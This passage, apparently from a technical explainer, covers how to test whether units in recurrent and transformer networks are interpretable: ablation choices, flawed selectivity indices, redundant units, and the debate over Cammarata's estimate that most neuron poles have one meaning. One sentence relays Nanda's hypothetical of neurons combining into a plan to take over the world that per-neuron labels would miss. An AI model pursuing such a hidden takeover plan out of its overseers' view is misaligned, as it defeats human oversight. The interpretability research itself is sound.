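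Even these channels need careful reading. Several mark a move with negative values, including channel 17 of the middle layer, which marks downward pushes, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The labels are also approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the channels' values from object positions and future moves. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels (which track the player's piece), and 0.40 for unlabeled channels. The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds because a linear prediction misses rejected plans and gradual changes.

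The interventions are stronger evidence. The first erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

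In the second, they edited channels according to their labels to make the network choose a different move, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves. For comparison, they did the same with the directions found by earlier probes.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Direction from a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
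| Direction from an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |
| Channels marking the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels marking the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |

The last two rates are the highest but the least surprising, because those channels feed the part of the network that picks the move. The rates for the path channels are more informative about the plan. The advantage over the probe is within the margin of error for boxes but clear for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain this advantage by noting that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. They attribute the agent-movement channels' lower score to moves where the agent pushes a box, because those channels don't determine what it does then.

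Knowing what the channels mean also let the researchers fix a failure. On boards larger than those used in training, the values in the path channels faded before a plan could extend from a box to its target. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 slowed the fading, and the network then solved zigzag puzzles up to 25 squares wide instead of 15.

These channels may be readable partly because of the network's design. Every square uses the same weights, so a channel has to work the same way all over the board, and moves in Sokoban come in only four directions. With 96 channels, the network also has room for several per direction. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights, and an automatic search found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each. The hidden state of an ordinary review classifier isn't divided by board square in this way.

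The account of the Sokoban network is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

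## Whether a readable unit matters to the classification

The labels on the Sokoban channels are convincing mainly because erasing or editing those channels changed how the network played. For a review classifier, the simplest equivalent is to ablate a single unit. In a recurrent network, the result depends on the time steps at which we fix the unit and the value we fix it at.

### Which steps to change

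To ablate a unit at one step, we let the network compute its new hidden state, overwrite that unit's value, and pass the altered state to the next step. The change then reaches every unit that takes input from the ablated one. The table below shows how setting unit 1 to zero at different steps affects the toy classifier on "slow but wonderful".

| Unit 1 at zero | Final unit 1 | Final unit 2 | Probability of "positive" |
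|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.53 | −0.39 | 86% |
| After "slow" only | 0.71 | −0.50 | 92% |
| After "but" only | 0.73 | −0.46 | 92% |
| After "wonderful" only | 0 | −0.39 | 69% |
| After every word | 0 | −0.51 | 74% |

Ablating unit 1 early makes the review look more positive because it erases part of the network's memory of "slow". Ablating it late makes the review look less positive because the readout loses the unit's evidence from "wonderful". Holding the unit at zero throughout combines the two effects, which partly cancel.

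An early change to one unit also spreads to the other. Setting unit 1 to zero after "slow" raises it by 0.46. After "but", unit 1 is still 0.34 higher than it would have been, and unit 2 is 0.08 lower. With more neutral words in between, as in a long review, the two changes would become about equal in size.

Ablating a unit at only the last step measures its direct contribution to the label, which we can calculate from the stored states and the readout weights. Ablating it at every step also measures its effect on the network's memory, so this is the better test of whether the network depends on the unit. The difference between the two results shows how much of the unit's effect passes through later states.

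In an LSTM, we also have to choose whether to set the cell state c or the hidden state h to zero. Suppose a cell holds the value 2 and its forget gate is close to 1. Setting h to zero for one step hides that value from the gates at the next step, but c still holds it and can supply it again. Setting c to zero erases the value.

### Which value to use

Setting a unit's z-score to zero sets its raw value to the mean, but setting the raw value to zero can be a much larger change. Suppose a unit has a mean of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a readout weight of 2. A raw value of zero is 18 standard deviations below the mean and lowers the score by 1.8 on average, while a typical change of one standard deviation moves the score by only 0.1. Ablating the unit to zero could therefore make it look essential when it mostly adds a constant to the score.

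The mean can also be unrealistic. A tanh unit that switches between −1 and 1 may have a mean near zero, a value it never takes. For the earlier unit that drifts from 0.02 to 0.80 over a review, the mean over all steps is 0.41, which is 7.8 standard deviations above its usual value at the first word. Using a separate mean for each step solves the problem for the drifting unit but not for the switching one. Copying the unit's value from the same step of another randomly chosen review would solve both, because the copied value is realistic but carries no information about the review being classified.

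*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing units in image classifiers at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their means. This may be because the units used ReLU, for which zero is the normal "off" value. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found the mean slightly less damaging in a few cases. Tanh units have no "off" value, so we can't tell from either result which constant is better for them.

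The result also depends on how damage is measured. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) sets a dimension to zero and, as *Sequential Interpretability* describes it, averages the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label over all texts. This detects changes too small to flip a label, but it gives heavy weight to texts whose correct label already has a probability near 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the size of the log-likelihood, so it counts about as much as the toy classifier's fall from 86% to 74%. The change in the raw score is easier to interpret.

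### A selectivity index that fails on z-scores

Ablating every unit is slow in a large network, so it would help if we could predict which units matter from their responses. Morcos and colleagues tried this with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class where that mean is highest, and μ_rest is its mean activation across the other classes. If the unit's activation is never negative, the index ranges from 0, when all the class means are equal, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class.

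If a unit averages 0.9 for its top class and 0.6 for the rest, its selectivity index is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. With six equally common classes, the unit's overall mean is 0.65. Subtracting that mean leaves 0.25 and −0.05, so the index becomes 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, which is outside its range.

The problem is worse than one impossible value. Suppose there are C equally common classes and the gap between μ_max and μ_rest is g. After centring, the two means are g(C − 1)/C and −g/C. Their difference is still g, but their sum is g(C − 2)/C, so the index is

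C / (C − 2)

The gap cancels out, so any unit whose class means differ at all scores 1.5 with six classes and 1.25 with ten, however selective it is. With two classes, the calculation divides by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the score, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

Raw tanh values don't work either. In a two-class network, a unit with class means of 0.5 and −0.4 has an index of 9, while the same unit with its signs flipped has an index of −9. Even with ReLU, the index can be low for a unit that signals a class by switching off. A unit that is at 1 for nine classes and at 0 for the tenth has an index of only 0.06.

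For a recurrent classifier, it would be better to use the AUC, mutual information, or the gap between class means divided by the standard deviation within classes. Z-scoring doesn't affect any of these measures.

### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues applied their index to three image classifiers: a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. In the convolutional networks, they treated each feature map (the grid of values one filter produces) as a unit. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test error rose.

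A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Mutual information was generally a poor predictor as well. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining a network through its most selective units could be misleading, though they tested selectivity only for classes, not for simpler features.

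Comparing units across layers may partly explain the negative correlation. Units in early layers were less selective, yet removing them did more damage, so pooling the layers could produce a negative correlation even if selective units mattered more within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 layers separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. Amjad and colleagues found a positive relationship within layers when they removed many units in order of selectivity from fully connected ReLU networks. Many recurrent classifiers have only one hidden layer, so the comparison within a layer is the relevant one for them, but Amjad and colleagues' result may not hold for tanh units.

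Removing a unit can also badly damage one class while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Selectivity was a good predictor of the largest drop in any one class, but not of the overall drop. With 365 classes, the worst drop will look large partly by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why the damaged classes so often matched what the unit responded to.

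The same thing could happen with two classes. If an ablation lowers accuracy on negative reviews from 90% to 80% and raises it on positive reviews from 90% to 99%, overall accuracy on a balanced test set falls by only half a point. Researchers should report accuracy separately for each class, and preferably for each type of text, since the LSTM's plural unit mattered only after plural subjects. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests recurrent networks that repeat words on 1,200 words in 12 groups, which differ in properties such as length and frequency, so that researchers can see which kinds of word an ablated network gets wrong.

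Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units at all. They added the average selectivity index to the training objective to reward or penalise it. In one CIFAR-10 network, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity in the first epochs impairs learning. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if it could later do without them.

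We can't tell from these experiments whether a particular trained network uses a particular unit. Training a network without selective units produces a different solution, so an ordinary network may still depend on its selective units. We also couldn't use the same penalty on a tanh RNN, because the index doesn't work for negative values.

### A 2026 study of selective units

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Morcos and colleagues and a newer study, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance to the task. The newer study deals with selective units but doesn't test whether networks need them to classify images.

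Dipani and Ratan Murty examined 35 trained vision models. They counted a unit as selective for faces, bodies or scenes if it responded more strongly to that category than to each of the others, with a t-statistic above 7 in every comparison. Unlike the selectivity index, a t-statistic doesn't change when we centre the values. All the trained models had such units, while none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion for all three categories.

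They then used the models' activations to predict brain-scan responses in people looking at the same images. Removing all the selective units hardly affected the predictions, but using only those units made them substantially worse. The information needed to predict the brain responses was therefore spread across many units. A model could still depend on its selective units to recognise faces. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle report in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* that removing selective units from their models caused specific recognition problems, which differed between categories.

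### Knocking out informative units in recurrent classifiers

In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) tested whether a unit's information predicts its importance in an RNN, which the image results leave open. They used vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 hidden units each. In one task, the network had to remember whether each of three sensor readings was above or below average. In the other, it had to report the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. Both tasks included a delay of one to five empty steps before the answer. They trained 20 networks of each type for every task and delay setting, and all reached at least 98% accuracy.

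For each of the three facts in a task, they measured how much information a set of units shared with both the input and the answer, excluding any that was also available from the units outside the set. They started with all 12 units in the set and repeatedly removed the one whose removal lost the least information, which ranked the units for each fact. They then tested the classifier by setting groups of units to zero after it had received all the input, from all 12 units down to only the most informative one.

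Knocking out units that carried one fact harmed the network's answers about that fact more than its answers about the others. Knocking out large groups harmed all its answers. This held for all three designs on both tasks, so it is good evidence that information can help locate the units a recurrent classifier uses. But the evidence mostly concerns groups, because Hintze and colleagues expected disturbing a single unit to have little effect. Many units also carried more than one fact.

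Their ranking handles duplicate units poorly. Suppose two units hold exactly the same bit. Moving the first out of the set loses the whole bit, because the information in the second is no longer exclusive to the set. Moving the second out then loses nothing. The method would assign the entire bit to one unit and nothing to the other, although the two are interchangeable.

In the GRUs and LSTMs, information was held in particular units from about three steps after it arrived, and mostly stayed there. In vanilla RNNs trained with a fixed delay, it moved between units from step to step. A unit could carry the block's size at one step and not at the next, so a label based on the final state would be wrong for earlier steps. The movement was much weaker in vanilla RNNs trained with varying delays, which had to be able to produce an answer at several different times.

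### Units that cover for each other

Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablating one unit may have little effect because other units carry the same information. Suppose ten identical units each add 1 to a classifier's score for a positive review. The score is 10, and the probability of "positive" is 99.995%. Removing one unit lowers the probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Removing nine lowers it to 73%, and removing the last lowers it to 50%. The last removal changes the probability about 3,000 times as much as the first, even though every unit adds the same amount to the score.

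In this example, using the score instead of the probability solves the problem, since each removal lowers the score by 1. That won't always work, because the rest of the network may react to the ablation. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region in mice preparing a movement. Activity on that side quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Apparently, each side could restore the other. Other units in an RNN could similarly restore a unit's value after a one-step ablation, which is another reason to hold the unit fixed at every step.

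Dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues note that a network can become robust to this by copying information into several units. Amjad and colleagues removed many units at once to account for such duplication. They also cite *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), which found that removing two units together often did more damage than the two separate removals added together. The toy review classifier's two units show the same effect.

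In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B, a non-recurrent language model, choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's top choice by an average of 0.42, from an average of 0.57. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

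One can also remove a direction from the hidden state, which removes that direction's information from every unit that carries it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language-model unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit's output barely affected predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. In the toy review classifier, removing the difference between the two units at every step brings the probability to 50%.

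That shows that the network uses the information, but not that it uses a particular unit's copy. We could also cite redundancy to defend any unit whose removal has no effect. To test this explanation, we can ablate the other units that carry the same information, then compare the results with the unit in question left alone and with it ablated too. If the network can use that unit's copy, as in the ten-unit example, leaving the unit alone should preserve some of the classifier's accuracy. The other units should be fixed at realistic values, because setting most of the hidden state to zero could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the information they carried.

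## How large a share of units counts as interpretable

To estimate what share of a network's units are interpretable, researchers have to apply one standard to every unit or to a random sample, because finding one readable unit that the network uses doesn't show how many others there are. The answer depends heavily on the standard. For GPT-2 XL, the language model whose neurons GPT-4 described unreliably, one estimate is 1.7% and another is about 70%, both from work by the same researcher, Nick Cammarata. GPT-2 XL and the other language models in this debate are transformers, the non-recurrent design behind most current language models.

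### Scoring a description

Scoring a description takes two sets of texts. A person or a language model sees the unit's values on the first set and writes the description. Someone who sees only the description then predicts the unit's values on the second set. The score is often the correlation between the predicted and real values, and the square of that correlation is the share of the unit's variance that the description explains.

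In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test descriptions of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions explained more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

The score also depends on which texts are in the second set. Suppose a tanh unit in a review classifier ends each review at one of four values:

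| Review | Share of reviews | Raw value | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the actors | 5% | 0.9 | 2.08 |
| Mentions the music | 15% | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 60% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Complains about the length | 20% | −0.8 | −1.68 |

Someone who looked only at the unit's highest values would describe it as "high when the review praises the actors". Suppose we test this description on five reviews with the highest values and five random ones, of which one mentions the music, one complains about the length and three do neither. The description explains 73% of the variance in those ten reviews but only 23% over all reviews, because reviews that praise the actors make up half of the test but a twentieth of the collection.

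Sampling from a neuron's whole range of activations avoids this. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article about neurons in an image network that respond to curves, sorted images by how strongly they activated each neuron and checked the weak activations too. The weakly activating images showed edges and angles, which are a natural extension of curves, so the article concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

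### A description for each pole

Even a perfect description of the invented unit's high values, covering both actors and music, would explain only 53% of its variance. The description "low when the review complains about the length" explains 71% on its own, but a reader could not infer it from a list of the unit's highest values. A unit like this needs separate descriptions for its high and low values.

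In a vanilla tanh network, the choice of which pole is high is arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of a unit's offset and of every weight connecting it to the words, the other units and the readout, the unit's values change sign and every class score stays the same. A description of only the high pole therefore covers whichever side training happened to make positive.

The positive and negative poles of a neuron's activation matter in transformers too. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP layers adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the network's running state at each token (roughly, each word), so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron whose negative activations promote the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a program that cracks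 passwords and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

Zero is a natural boundary between an MLP neuron's two poles because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output, but after z-scoring, zero is only the unit's mean. If a tanh unit rests at −0.9 for 95% of reviews and jumps to 0.5 for the other 5%, its z-scores are −0.23 and 4.36. The negative score is just the unit at rest, so counting it as a second readable pole would inflate the total.

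The share of readable poles can also differ from the share of neurons with two readable poles. If 90% of poles are readable, 80% to 90% of neurons could have two readable poles, depending on whether the unreadable poles belong to the same neurons. The invented unit could count as two half-readable poles or as one polysemantic unit.

### Cammarata's essay and the objections to it

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata gave a far higher estimate than his 2023 project had. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, based it on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also went back to GPT-2 XL and found one main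 meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

In the essay, Cammarata mainly argues against superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. On that view, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same neuron because they rarely interfere with each other. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one feature and then builds related ones from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

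His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He helped make it famous as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but now says it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its value in the opposite direction.

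IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. This is a serious objection because a broad enough concept can cover almost anything. For example, if we said that the invented review unit tracks "the craft of film-making" at its high pole, actors and music would count as one meaning instead of two, even though the unit hasn't changed.

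A broad description is useful if it predicts something that the list of examples doesn't. For example, "craft" implies that the unit should also rise when a review praises the costumes. If it stays at zero, "actors and music" was the better description. The V-shape account does well by this standard because it also covers flames and fox faces, which are neither cats nor cars. But it may be incomplete. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. The "iy" neuron is harder to defend. Its history explains why it responds to "do it yourself", but someone who knew only that it responded to "iy" and "diy" would have had trouble predicting what it would respond to next.

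Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times reports his worry that partly understanding a neuron can't guarantee a complete picture. In its example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and an accurate description of each neuron wouldn't reveal the plan. For someone who wants to rule out a behaviour, unexplained activations and combinations of neurons matter more than the average neuron, and a share of 90% doesn't account for either. Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

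Cammarata himself warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

He is also "somewhat against trying to standardize things across all neurons" and prefers to trust each neuron's natural range. Percentiles illustrate his concern most clearly. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 at one token in a thousand and stays below 1 at the rest. The top 3% of its values are that one strong activation and 29 weak ones, so a description of the top 3% would mostly describe the weak ones. Z-scores avoid this problem because they preserve the gap between 1 and 10.

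### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ in more than their dates:

| Network | Units counted | Standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All neurons | Description explains over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | One main job | About 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the standard for interpretability, the tools, or both, since the model is still GPT-2 XL and the sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points. The standards are very different, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description predicts its exact values badly. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not "apples-to-apples".

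Better tools clearly account for some of the rise. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's story of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. When decoded, the strings contained words with "pr". A tool that couldn't decode them would have listed two unrelated functions. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions partly because the tool examined only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. But we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from a different standard without scoring the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL by the 2023 measure, and none of these accounts reports such a score.

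The rise from 70% to 90% may be partly due to the model, but the unit being counted also changed from neurons to poles. InceptionV1 provides better evidence that the network itself matters. Cammarata says that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after he retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data. He judged which neurons were easy to interpret himself, but the difference is too large to be explained by somewhat generous judging.

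### Predicting and replacing a neuron's values

The technical paper that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't directly test the 90% figure. The team had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

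In one test, a judge used the description to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Because most neurons do not fire on most text, a judge with this accuracy can still produce many more false positives than correct ones. If a neuron fires in 10 of 1,000 passages and the judge makes 5% errors on both kinds, it will correctly flag nine or ten passages and wrongly flag about 50, so only about one in six of its positive predictions will be right.

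A more demanding test replaced the neuron's activations with values simulated from the description. Where the neuron's activation was high, the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage that ablating the neuron did to the model's predictions. This test improves on a correlation because errors count only to the extent that they affect the network.

The same test would suit a recurrent classifier. In the toy review network, holding unit 1 at zero throughout "slow but wonderful" lowers the probability of "positive" from 86% to 74%. Suppose we describe the unit as "−0.5 after a negative word, 0.5 after a positive one, and otherwise unchanged". Overwriting it with the values this predicts for the three words, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, gives a probability of 85%, which recovers 88% of the lost score. In a recurrent network, each wrong value affects later steps, so a description can't do well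 just by matching the unit's final value.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either a single group of related functions or one group that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap instead judged neurons by what they add to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another would pass this test, so many neurons could still be polysemantic.

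### How many neurons the model needs at once

Describing a model's strong activations would explain little if the model depended on thousands of weak ones. Tigges and colleagues therefore set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero and found that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Arora and colleagues found in January 2026 that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as features from sparse autoencoders, so switching to learned features wouldn't necessarily give a shorter account of how a model does a task. Neither result shows that a person can say what each remaining neuron does.

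The 92.2% figure also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts, while one shared expert is always on. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, though ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

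inneratom-ai, a little-known group posting on the forum LessWrong for the first time, then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those activations were at poles nobody understood, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, there would be more than 8,000 unexplained activations at every token. That gives some idea of why Nanda doubts that a partial reading can guarantee much.

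The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so their strongest activations must come from those tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hadn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had yet to run its own test of the 90% claim.

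### High scores in networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders produce features with high interpretability scores even when they are trained on transformers with random weights. One possible reason is that text is already highly structured, and a random network preserves much of that structure. If a feature is active on one word and closely related words, a description will predict its activity well whether or not the network has learned to use the word.

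This control tested learned features instead of single neurons, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's figure. Some features of trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, but an average score often can't show how many do. A share of readable units, like a single match, therefore needs to be compared with results from an untrained network. If 90% of poles passed in a trained network and 70% passed in a random one, the 90% would mostly reflect the text and the scoring method.

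For a recurrent classifier, it would help to compare the descriptions as well as their scores. A random unit's activation may well rise after "wonderful", but it is much less likely to rise only when a review praises a film and then takes the praise back.

### What transfers to recurrent units

The scoring methods and the need to test both poles over the whole range carry over to recurrent classifiers, but the percentages don't. A transformer's MLP neuron computes a value for one token and adds its contribution to a separate running state. In a vanilla RNN, the units are the running state, so each must preserve information as well as compute something new. A unit's value may therefore depend on a word from much earlier, which makes the unit harder to describe from the nearby text. An LSTM's cells are also more like a transformer's running state than its MLP neurons.

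The sparsity results are especially unlikely to transfer to a classifier that adds up evidence. In the earlier example, 100 independent units are each a fifth of a standard deviation higher after positive reviews, and their sum classifies 84% of reviews correctly. Keeping only the most extreme 8% of the z-scores and setting the others to zero lowers accuracy to about 73%. Much of the evidence is in values near the mean, which a description of the extremes leaves out. In a saturated tanh unit, by contrast, most values are near −1 or 1, so the top 3% look much like the rest.

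The networks also differ in size. Cammarata trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. Neurons in the smaller versions covered more general concepts, such as cars rather than particular kinds of car. If RNNs behave the same way, a small review classifier should have units for general properties such as sentiment, and a larger one should have units for praise of the acting or complaints about the price. This prediction is based on image networks, and the small GRUs give a reason to doubt it, because they stored several symbols in the same directions at different magnitudes.

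Karpathy's rough estimate that 5% of LSTM cells were interpretable doesn't carry over to a classifier, because it used a different standard and a network trained to predict characters. But a classifier with 200 units has at most 400 poles, so researchers could describe every pole instead of a sample and score the descriptions on new reviews. They could then report how the share of readable poles changes as the required score rises, and plot the same curve for a network with random weights for comparison.
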